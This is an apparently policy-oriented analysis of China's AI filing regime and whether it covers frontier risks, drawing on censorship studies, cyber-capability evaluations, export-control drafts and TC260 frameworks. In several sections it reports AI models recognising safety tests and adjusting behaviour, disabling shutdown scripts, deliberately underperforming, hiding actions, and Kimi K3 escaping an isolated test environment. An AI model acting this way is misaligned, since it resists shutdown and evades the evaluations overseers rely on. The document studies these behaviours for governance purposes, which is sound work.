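In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared how Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and models from elsewhere, such as GPT-4o, answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu think differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain it.

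*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) measured refusal rates between July and September 2025, using prompts based on Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's average was low because most Wikipedia articles have nothing to do with Chinese politics, while its refusals clustered on subjects such as the political persecution of intellectuals.

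Counting refusals can also understate how often models avoid political requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gave four Chinese models requests in which the task stayed the same and the political subject changed. In Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels or heavily qualifying everything, compared with 2% in English. A filing assessor who looked only for outright refusals might count many of those Chinese-language answers as helpful.

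CAISI found a similar difference between languages in Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. The gap is larger than one might expect, because the filing standard requires test questions in every language that a service supports. Developers may be concentrating on the language that officials and most of their users read.

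None of these studies compared the same model before and after a filing. Chinese developers also face other censorship rules and train partly on a censored internet, so the review is only one likely cause of how their models answer. The studies are still fairly strong evidence that the state can get companies to change what their models say. A regulator of dangerous capabilities would need the same influence over developers, and would have to watch for the same tendency to fix a problem mainly where officials are likely to look.

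Political controls can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with information operations, which are organised campaigns to manipulate opinion. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. The benchmark then added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The results indicated that political censorship, rather than caution about manipulation, explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models. Their overall refusal rates would therefore overstate their safeguards against manipulation.

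### What China's own tests of coding models found

CAICT, the state-affiliated institute that rated the 15 models discussed earlier, published its full results in November 2025. All were open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Besides the medium ratings mentioned above, CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low and two as high.

It tested for faults, such as broken code, and for misuse, such as requests for malware. According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

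Taken alone, the 9.5% figure would pass a content test, since it is under the filing standard's limit of 10% bad answers. CAICT treated this part of the test as high risk because it was assessing how much damage the outputs could do.

Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek both helped to write the 2025 filing standard, so they almost certainly understood what the state wanted from a safe model. Their models still lacked strong protection against cyber misuse. CAICT's findings are hard to use in detail because most of the reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI, so outsiders can't check whether the weakest models also belonged to filed services.

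CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. The two can overlap, as another of its tests shows. With the company Ant Group, CAICT examined the written reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produced before answering and found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new kind of content security risk. Researchers elsewhere use a similar technique to look for signs that a model is planning to deceive them, but the people reading the reasoning have to know what deception looks like.

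Some researchers in China already test models for dangerous capabilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners built PACEbench, which tests whether models can attack networks with several machines and real defences. None of the seven models tested got past those defences. According to Import AI, another study from the laboratory, a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, reached conclusions similar to those of Western developers. These studies are good evidence that China has the expertise, but they come from research institutes, not from the offices that approve chatbots.

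### What the American and British tests found

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July. Their results are the best public evidence of what Chinese models could do at those dates.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It used a method from educational testing that places models and tasks on a single scale. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

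p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. On CAISI's version of this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

DeepSeek's own results had put it only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included two that were not public, so developers had less opportunity to prepare. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai also claimed higher coding ability for GLM-5.2 than CAISI measured on its private test.

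In any regime that relies on companies to test themselves, as the filing regime largely does, companies may misreport what their models can do. A company seeking approval would be more likely to understate a dangerous ability than to overstate it, but in both cases the regulator needs test questions that the company has not seen.

Kimi K3 was stronger at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, so scores can shift between evaluations.) In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench's most serious category, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models succeeded on an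 average of 20.

Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The two institutes acknowledged that the simulated network had no defenders, that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the network's designers had left a route open on purpose. The institutes could also run only some of their usual cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models in general moved closer to closed models in cyber ability during the year, according to the British institute's first public analysis of the subject. Test results also go out of date quickly. By 23 October, Willison (2026) was trying out Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the model the institutes had tested three months earlier.

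In August 2026, Kimi K3 also got out of an isolated test environment at the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

The main worry with a content test is that a company will train its model on the test questions, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, the model itself may behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested.

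Neo Research, an evaluation laboratory in Singapore, found that several leading Chinese models could tell when they were being tested. It used a version of a test from the American developer Anthropic to place them in fictional situations where their goals or continued operation were under threat. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that some models recognised the evaluation and adjusted their behaviour, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on awareness of being tested. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

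A model can notice that a scenario is artificial and still behave as it would in real life, so the 60% does not measure how often it deceives its testers. But an evaluator now has to work out why a model behaved well, by making the scenario more realistic, reading the model's reasoning, or comparing its behaviour when it does and does not suspect a test. The filing standard does not require these checks, and an official who has spent years marking answers to political questions would have had little reason to learn them.

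### What developers publish

Outsiders have little basis for judging how much safety testing Chinese developers already do, because very few results are published. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of the releases had a published safety result that could be matched to a specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

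The count is weak evidence about how much testing takes place, because the firms may have tested in private. They almost certainly did for public chatbots built on their own models, since a filing requires a self-assessment with test results, and neither the companies nor the CAC normally publishes that assessment. The count also goes back to 2021, before the filing regime existed, and treats major new models and small variants alike.

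It is better evidence of the filing regime's effect on openness. Three years of compulsory testing have not led the companies to publish safety results routinely. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested its V3.2 model for safety before releasing it in late 2025. CAISI's reports, by contrast, describe their benchmarks and settings in enough detail for other researchers to criticise them.

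### What a regulator could reuse

Much of the filing routine would still be useful for testing dangerous capabilities. A regulator could add questions on biology or cyberattacks to the test banks that companies already maintain, and keep the most sensitive ones for its own testers. The CAC's unpublished questions already serve the same purpose as CAISI's private benchmarks.

The documents would be the easiest part of the regime to adapt to capability testing, especially the 2025 standard's appendix of checks. For example, to check data that a company collected itself, the assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for records of when and where the company obtained them, then examines 100 of them for material that others had said could not be collected. A regulator could use the same format to explain how to confirm that a company ran a cyber test with the required number of attempts, kept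 the logs and reported every result. A competent auditor could do that without being able to design the test.

Officials in Guangdong also ask for a test account without the company's additional moderation. CAISI similarly used versions of the American models with the outer safeguards switched off when it measured their cyber abilities. Officials in at least one large Chinese province are therefore used to asking companies for such a version, though a test account gives them less access than CAISI had to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

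The current standard is meant to guide third-party evaluators as well as companies, and the rules also provide for companies to repeat their own assessments after important updates. Repeat tests matter even more for dangerous capabilities, because better tools or further training can give an old model new abilities. Someone outside the company would also have to run these tests, at least for the strongest models.

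On present evidence, content tests prepare the CAC to administer dangerous-capability tests but not to design them or interpret their results. The regime does not supply the judgement needed to choose the right task, push a model to its limit and decide whether the result is alarming.

A blind trial could overturn this assessment. Independent specialists could prepare several versions of a model, some with a dangerous ability that appears only in long tasks with software tools, and submit them to the CAC's usual testers and contractors under the normal filing procedure. If the testers reliably identified the dangerous versions, they would have learned much more from reviewing content than the written standard suggests. Without such a trial, the most persuasive evidence would be a case in which the CAC withheld approval from a chatbot with acceptable outputs because of the underlying model's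 capabilities.

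## Does the review reach the models that matter most for safety?

Even an excellent test only helps with models that somebody submits. China requires a company to file a generative AI service if it is offered to the public on the mainland and could influence public opinion. But dangerous capabilities belong to the underlying model, which may exist for months before any such service opens and may reach people by other routes.

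| Situation | What the filing rules require |
|---|---|
| A model in training | Nothing yet. The standard has rules on training data, but officials see the evidence only when the company files a service. |
| A model used only inside its developer | Nothing |
| Research use | Nothing, unless the public can use the model |
| A product sold only to businesses | An algorithm registry entry as a technical supplier, and sometimes the large-model filing |
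| A launch abroad first | Nothing until the service opens to the public in mainland China |
| Publication of a model's weights | No explicit duty |
| A major update to a filed model | A new in-house assessment, and a report to officials if the filing information changes |
| An agent built on a filed model | Local registration if it only calls the model, or a new filing if the company has fine-tuned it |

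### Before a model has any public users

Frontier models start out in the first three situations in the table, when theft or an accident is already possible. Kimi K3 escaped from an isolated environment at the British AI Security Institute during testing, so this kind of accident can happen without any public users. If the same thing had happened at a Chinese developer before launch, officials would have had no reason under the filing rules to know that the model existed.

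The research exemption is sensible for most models. A university would run fewer experiments if it had to write 2,000 test questions for each one, and few of its models could do much harm. But the exemption has no upper limit, so it applies equally to a student's project and a national laboratory's strongest model.

### Business customers and users abroad

It is unclear how fully the review covers business products. According to Bit Wise, Baidu has two algorithm registry entries for its ERNIE model, one as the provider of a public app and website and one as a technical supplier to business clients. Pi and colleagues found that technical suppliers of generative AI account for 20% of the registry, or roughly 1,160 entries. Because registering as a technical supplier avoids the hands-on tests, Bit Wise thought some companies might concentrate on business customers instead.

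This division is reasonable for content control, because a company's internal assistant has a small audience. Audience size matters much less for weapons or cyberattacks. A business customer may also get more useful access than the public does, such as an interface for running thousands of automated requests.

Bit Wise pointed out that companies could also open a service overseas while they wait for a decision in China. Whether a company must file depends on where its users are, regardless of who built the model, so an American company has to file before it offers its AI to the Chinese public, while a company in Hangzhou that serves only foreigners does not.

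### Open weights, updates and agents

Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to "those providing generative AI services" and does not mention publishing weights. A developer that runs a public chatbot in China needs a filing for the chatbot, but the article does not require it to file before publishing the weights. Anyone in China who then downloads the model and builds a public service on it must also file. The CAC may therefore examine several products based on one open-weight model without ever deciding whether the model should be available for download.

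The 2025 standard also removed some indirect pressure on developers when it dropped the requirement to build on a filed foundation model.

Updates leave a smaller gap, since the developer must repeat its own assessment after important ones. But the developer decides which updates are important, and the assessment doesn't test whether the new version can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't, which is the most important question for safety.

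Agents, which let a model work through a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line, are a harder case. A model's dangerous abilities may show up only in such tasks, as with GLM-5.2 and cyberattacks, yet an agent built on a filed model goes through a lighter procedure than the model did. Regulators issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, but the Cyberspace Administration of China still sends any application that calls a filed model to local registration, whatever tools it gives the model.

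### What the record shows about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the obvious company to check because it is well known and its models are easy to download. Its first algorithm registry entry appeared in the batch the CAC published in June 2024. Pi and colleagues note that this was seven months before the launch that made the company famous. By November 2025, DeepSeek had two entries.

These entries probably cover products rather than individual models. Baidu has two entries for ERNIE, one for a public service and one for technical supply, and DeepSeek's two entries may be divided the same way. The public part of an entry gives the algorithm's name, category and purpose, the company, the product and the filing number, but has no field for the model version.

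The large-model filing, which includes the tests, is separate from the algorithm registry. DeepSeek should have one if it offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on its own model, but the registry data do not show when it completed that filing or which version officials tested. An early entry in the algorithm registry is not evidence that anyone in government had tested the model DeepSeek released in January 2025.

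The record is no clearer for later models. V3.2 came out in late 2025, and CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports a November 2026 ranking that includes a model called V4-Flash-0731. The record doesn't show whether DeepSeek published the weights for any of these models before a separate filing, after one or without one. The rules allow it to publish weights in all three cases, so even a complete filing history might reveal little about how the state decides on open releases. It would at least show whether DeepSeek takes its public chatbot back to officials when the model behind it changes.

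### Phones and companions

The regime has spread to new kinds of product. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run a generative model on the phone itself, including Apple Intelligence, according to 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026) reports three more on 23 September, including YOYO Claw. These are probably the three on-device services in the CAC's notice for September and October. The notice also lists one new service for human-like interaction, the category that covers companion chatbots.

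Checking on-device services before launch makes sense because they are harder to control afterward than a website. A company can change the filter on its own servers within minutes, but a model on a phone may answer without contacting a server. Apple's filing also shows that a very large foreign company will go through the procedure to reach Chinese users.

The CAC has extended its review to more of the ways ordinary people encounter AI, as one would expect of a content regulator, but this has not brought the review much closer to frontier models. A model that fits in a phone's memory is far smaller than the strongest ones, and the worry about companion chatbots is their effect on users.

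### An export rule based on capability

A different ministry has come closer to regulating the models themselves. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology, opened a public consultation on adding 40 technologies to China's list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

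The announcement also created a duty that took effect the same day. Until the revised list comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export is already under way. The duty applies when:

- ownership of the technology passes abroad
- a company licenses Chinese technology for use abroad
- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party
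- the ministry specifically requires registration, for example by notice

The company mainly has to state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what the export is worth. The announcement does not list safety test results among this information.

The draft export limits depend partly on what a technology can do. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the ministries want to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The filing standard mentions neither among its 31 risks. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that exports of large models with more than 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026)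 also reports that the controls focus on the highest-ranked models.

According to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, some export limits would depend on a model's training data rather than its ability. Models trained on China's "core data" could not be exported, and those trained on "important data" would be restricted, whatever their size. High-performing agents would generally be restricted, but those built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would be banned from export.

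Consultation closed on 15 November, and these are the terms of the draft, so the final list may differ.

A model's parameter count is easy to check but is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), which puts it well above the proposed limit. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion, about a seventh of the limit, but 量子位 reports that it came third for coding in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, and tied for third on agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leader. Its developers kept it under 300 billion parameters so that agents, which call a model many times in a row, would run quickly. A rule based only on size would not cover it, though the draft's other criteria might.

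### Why this is not a safety review

The ministry's stated reasons closely resemble those for frontier safety. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use the listed technology to attack critical systems, and said the aim was to keep AI under human control. In a longer version of the interview, in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the spokesperson also mentions preventing technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly. This is good evidence that part of the Chinese government sees some AI abilities as dangerous in themselves. But the same draft also covers solar cell manufacturing, where the motive is more likely to be protecting an industrial lead than preventing a catastrophe.

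An export official decides who may receive a technology, while a safety reviewer decides whether anyone should have it yet, and with what precautions. Under the draft, a company could offer a restricted model to hundreds of millions of people in China without any export review. A model above the threshold would need a licence to go abroad even if thorough tests had found nothing dangerous.

The draft covers new open-weight releases but would hardly ever delay one. The announcement excludes technology that is already public, which would include Kimi K3's published weights. Future open releases would get an automatic licence, and Xinhua quotes the spokesperson as saying approval would come more or less as soon as the company reported the export.

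The registration already in force seems to work at about that speed. 玉渊谭天 reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing, so the process took a week at most. In the same time, the British and American institutes completed only a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, limited to cyber abilities. The 玉渊谭天 article does not name the models that DeepSeek and MiniMax released or mention any safety test.

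The CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October, so it can have recorded an update from at most one of the two companies. The other may have reported its change later, since companies have ten working days, or may not have changed its Chinese service. But the Commerce Ministry may have known in October about a new model that the CAC's reviewers did not examine.

The spokesperson said that offering a restricted model abroad through a website, app or API does not count as exporting it, because the technology stays in China. Installing it on computers abroad does count, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. A Chinese developer could therefore offer a very capable model online without a filing or an export licence, as long as all its users were abroad. A model used only in-house would also need neither.

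### Moving the review earlier

To reach these models, Chinese law would need a trigger that depends on the model rather than its audience. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to notify the regulator and have the model tested for dangerous capabilities before using it widely in-house, giving any customer access or publishing the weights. The exemption in the Interim Measures for research and internal use would then apply only to models below the threshold.

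The drafting might be the easiest part, because the CAC and its partner agencies issued the Interim Measures themselves, and departmental rules rank low enough in China's legal system to be changed without a vote in the legislature. However, the CAC's authority grew out of online information services, so a duty that applied to a model with no users might need a stronger basis, such as a State Council regulation or a new law.

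A stricter rule for open weights would also meet resistance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China cannot match American computing power, so it releases models openly and lets developers around the world improve them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, describes speculation since January 2025 that Beijing would eventually force a more closed approach, while the open releases continued. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness".

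A tiered rule could reduce this conflict by exempting most releases. Delay would still set back the few models in the top tier. CAISI estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If a safety review took two months, the current average for a filing in Beijing, the gap would grow to about ten months.

The regulator would first have to find out which models exist. Companies file under the current regime because they want to launch, but they have no commercial reason to report a model that will stay in-house. The law could require developers to report large training runs and require data centres to report customers who use unusual amounts of computing. A developer can estimate a run's computing needs before it starts, at about six operations per active parameter per training token. The model's capabilities become clear only later, so the regulator would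 use a computing threshold to determine which developers had to report, and tests to determine which models needed precautions.

Testers would then need to test an unreleased model, either on the developer's premises or on government machines secure enough to protect its weights from theft by foreign intelligence services. They would have to test it again when the developer trained it further or gave it new tools. Each review would also need a deadline, because a company expecting an open-ended delay would have a strong reason to stay just under the threshold.

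Finally, the regulator would need the power to forbid developers from publishing model weights. Withholding a filing number can keep a chatbot out of Chinese app stores, but it does not stop a developer from uploading the weights to a download site abroad.

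## Is China extending its review to frontier risks?

Chinese leaders and standards bodies now openly discuss the danger that AI could escape human control. But no published filing rule, national standard or official draft law appears to require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before launch. In 2025 TC260 removed the filing standard's sentence about weapons and self-copying AI.

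In an interview that ChinAI summarised in March 2026, Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that China's regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The regulation relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

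Officials may test for frontier risks in private. The CAC does not publish its testers' questions, and some could concern cyberattacks or pathogens. But if so, developers would not know which model abilities might delay a launch, so they could not plan precautions for them.

China's moves on frontier risk range from statements by officials through voluntary standards to binding duties. Only a binding duty, or a voluntary standard that the CAC uses in the filing, can keep a model off the market. Apart from the Commerce Ministry's export controls, these are the main moves so far:

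| Measure | Issued by | Level | Effect on the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Voluntary | None |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Party leadership and State Council | Plan for government bodies | None |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments, January 2026 | National legislature | Binding, but with no detailed duties on AI | None |
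| AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, February 2026 | CAICT | Voluntary | None |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other institutions | Binding | None, because the review is separate |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | CAC, planning agency and industry ministry | Policy guidance | None yet, but stricter filing may follow in some sectors |
| New safety benchmark, July 2026 | Research centre led by the industry ministry | Voluntary, in development | None |
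| Announcement on AI legislation, November 2026 | Planning agency | Statement | None until a law or standard follows |

The emergency plan lists AI safety among the risks the authorities should watch for. This brings AI accidents into the national emergency system, but the plan's instructions are for government bodies and add nothing to what a company submits before launch.

### Three versions of one framework

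TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law, and the second as more of an instruction manual. The CAC guided the work on all three versions, and its technical bodies helped draft the latest, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

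The three versions first describe loss of control as a distant possibility and later as something developers have begun to see. In 2024, The Straits Times reports, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In 2025 it added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

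TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes incidents that the industry has already reported. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 points out that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable, a problem that its filing standard does not address.

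The treatment of misuse has changed too. Geopolitechs reports that the first two versions covered AI that helps malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The 2026 version has a new section on cybersecurity, which describes attackers who can run a complex operation by giving instructions in ordinary language, and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

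In 2025, Sheehan and Singer noted growing worry about the abuse of open models. According to the 2026 text, these models are hard to govern because users can remove or weaken the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. But the text also criticises closed models, because one company sets their safety rules and outsiders can hardly check them. It therefore gives regulators little reason to prefer closed models, which matches Xi's support for open source.

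The 2025 version of the framework introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The 2026 version grades them by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The filing procedure has no intelligence criterion. If the CAC added one, officials could treat a very capable model as high-risk even if it had few users.

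The framework is not compulsory. In a television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it guidance, but added that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. The filing standard, which is also formally voluntary, is a precedent, but it contains specific tests. The framework mainly lists risks and recommended measures, so someone would still have to write the tests.

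### Agents as a way in

In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety that could write standards for frontier risks. It chose Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou called at the first meeting for work on frontier risks before they arrive.

The committee's priorities for the year are more modest. They are:

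- classifying and grading AI applications
- assessing how mature AI security capabilities are
- companion services
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Weapons are not on the list. By April 2026, TC260 had also not updated its January 2025 standards plan to match the second framework, and it released the third framework five months later. So TC260 is identifying risks faster than it is writing standards for them.

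Agents may be the quickest way to bring frontier testing into the filing. TC260 has published a 90-page report on agent safety, summarised in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, including one on testing and evaluation. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as leaked data or agents using tools without permission, but the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

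Testing an agent requires giving the model tools and a long task. Such a test would therefore give officials a much better chance of catching GLM-5.2's readiness to work on cyberattacks, which single questions missed. Officials could later use the same equipment to test models on more dangerous tasks, although specialists would have to design those tasks.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents could speed this up. The CAC issued them with the economic planning agency (the NDRC) and the industry ministry, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

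A summary on the blog appsecadventures, *chinas first policy framework for ai* (2026), adds that agents in high-risk sectors (finance, healthcare, government and the judiciary) would face stricter filing, testing and certification. If regulators turn this into a rule, it would be the first item in the table to change what a company has to file. But it would again sort products by use, so a general coding agent that could break into company networks might fall outside all four sectors.

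### What the law adds

The Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI since its amendments took effect in January 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that the new provision sets no detailed compliance duties but gives later AI rules a basis in statute. That could help the CAC, whose testing has so far had little explicit legal support, though the provision does not itself require testing.

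The binding rule that comes closest to covering frontier development is outside the filing regime. On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. According to Concordia AI, these committees review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. A draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase.

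These measures cover research, which the Interim Measures exempt, so they could make a company consider a model's dangers long before it has any users. But the reviewers may be the company's own staff or a service centre that it hires, and at the start of a project there is no finished model to test. A strict committee could still demand tests at set points during training. Whether committees will do so depends partly on the supporting standards for risk assessment and reviewers' skills that CAICT and another standards institute plan to write.

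A general AI law could go much further than the current filing rules, which require nothing during training and internal use. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC announced that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a model, which could cover those stages. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators would also have to manage risks better and disclose safety problems, incidents and vulnerabilities.

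In the same announcement, Wang promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, and regulatory sandboxes, which let them try new products under relaxed rules. These promises are consistent with the NDRC's earlier role in softening the generative AI rules. According to Legal 500, the legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish an official draft law. Two articles in state media had argued in April that a unified law would be premature or too rigid.

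Chinese legal scholars have drafted their own AI laws to address the gap. The model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) would license high-risk AI activities. It would also require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophic crises, and would extend this duty to agents. A shorter draft from Nanjing University lists a capability for "social mobilization" as a feature that can make an AI activity high-risk, which is close to the phrase that already triggers the filing. These academic proposals do not currently bind companies.

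### Who would do the testing

China has several bodies that could test frontier models, but the one with power over launches does not have the most relevant experience.

| Body | What it has tested | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|
| CAC, its local offices and technical centres | Mainly the content of public AI services | Can withhold a filing number |
| CAICT, under the industry ministry | Hallucinations, coding models and agents on devices | None known; certifies companies that volunteer |
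| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattack skills and other frontier risks in Chinese and Western models | None known |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No known tests of its own, though its members run them | None known |

The CAC's technical staff know that their tests have gaps. When the 2026 framework came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). The filing standard has required companies to check for backdoors since November 2025, so the CAC may not yet have a reliable way to verify some of its existing requirements.

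In the same report, a researcher at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

CAICT is an obvious candidate to do the outside verification. When it launched its safety benchmark in 2024, the topics included models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The results it published in 2025 were narrower, with those for the first quarter covering only hallucinations (made-up answers) and the later ones covering coding models.

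In February 2026 CAICT widened the benchmark again. The new version includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, so a state-affiliated institute now has a written plan to test for frontier risks. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that plan, and Concordia AI found it unclear when CAICT would run the rest. Companies that register can earn a certificate, but registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

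In CAICT's early results for 2026, agents running on devices rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A review focused mainly on content would have made these products look much safer, which is why the wider plan matters.

The industry ministry's newer benchmark seems to be returning to a focus on content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre led by the ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to help build the benchmark. It will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre is probably using the same list. If so, the benchmark could make content tests more consistent, and its stress tests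 and jailbreak attempts could make them tougher, but it would add little on weapons or loss of control.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant technical skill. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Paul Triolo calls it perhaps China's most capable institution for evaluating frontier systems. The lab trains large models, so its staff understand how training changes a model and how test questions can leak into training data. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks.

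Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before launch, or that its findings automatically affect approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so Alibaba or DeepSeek might reasonably object to giving a competitor their unreleased weights, and outsiders might wonder whether the laboratory judged its own models as strictly as theirs. A law could give the laboratory access but would also have to address this conflict of interest.

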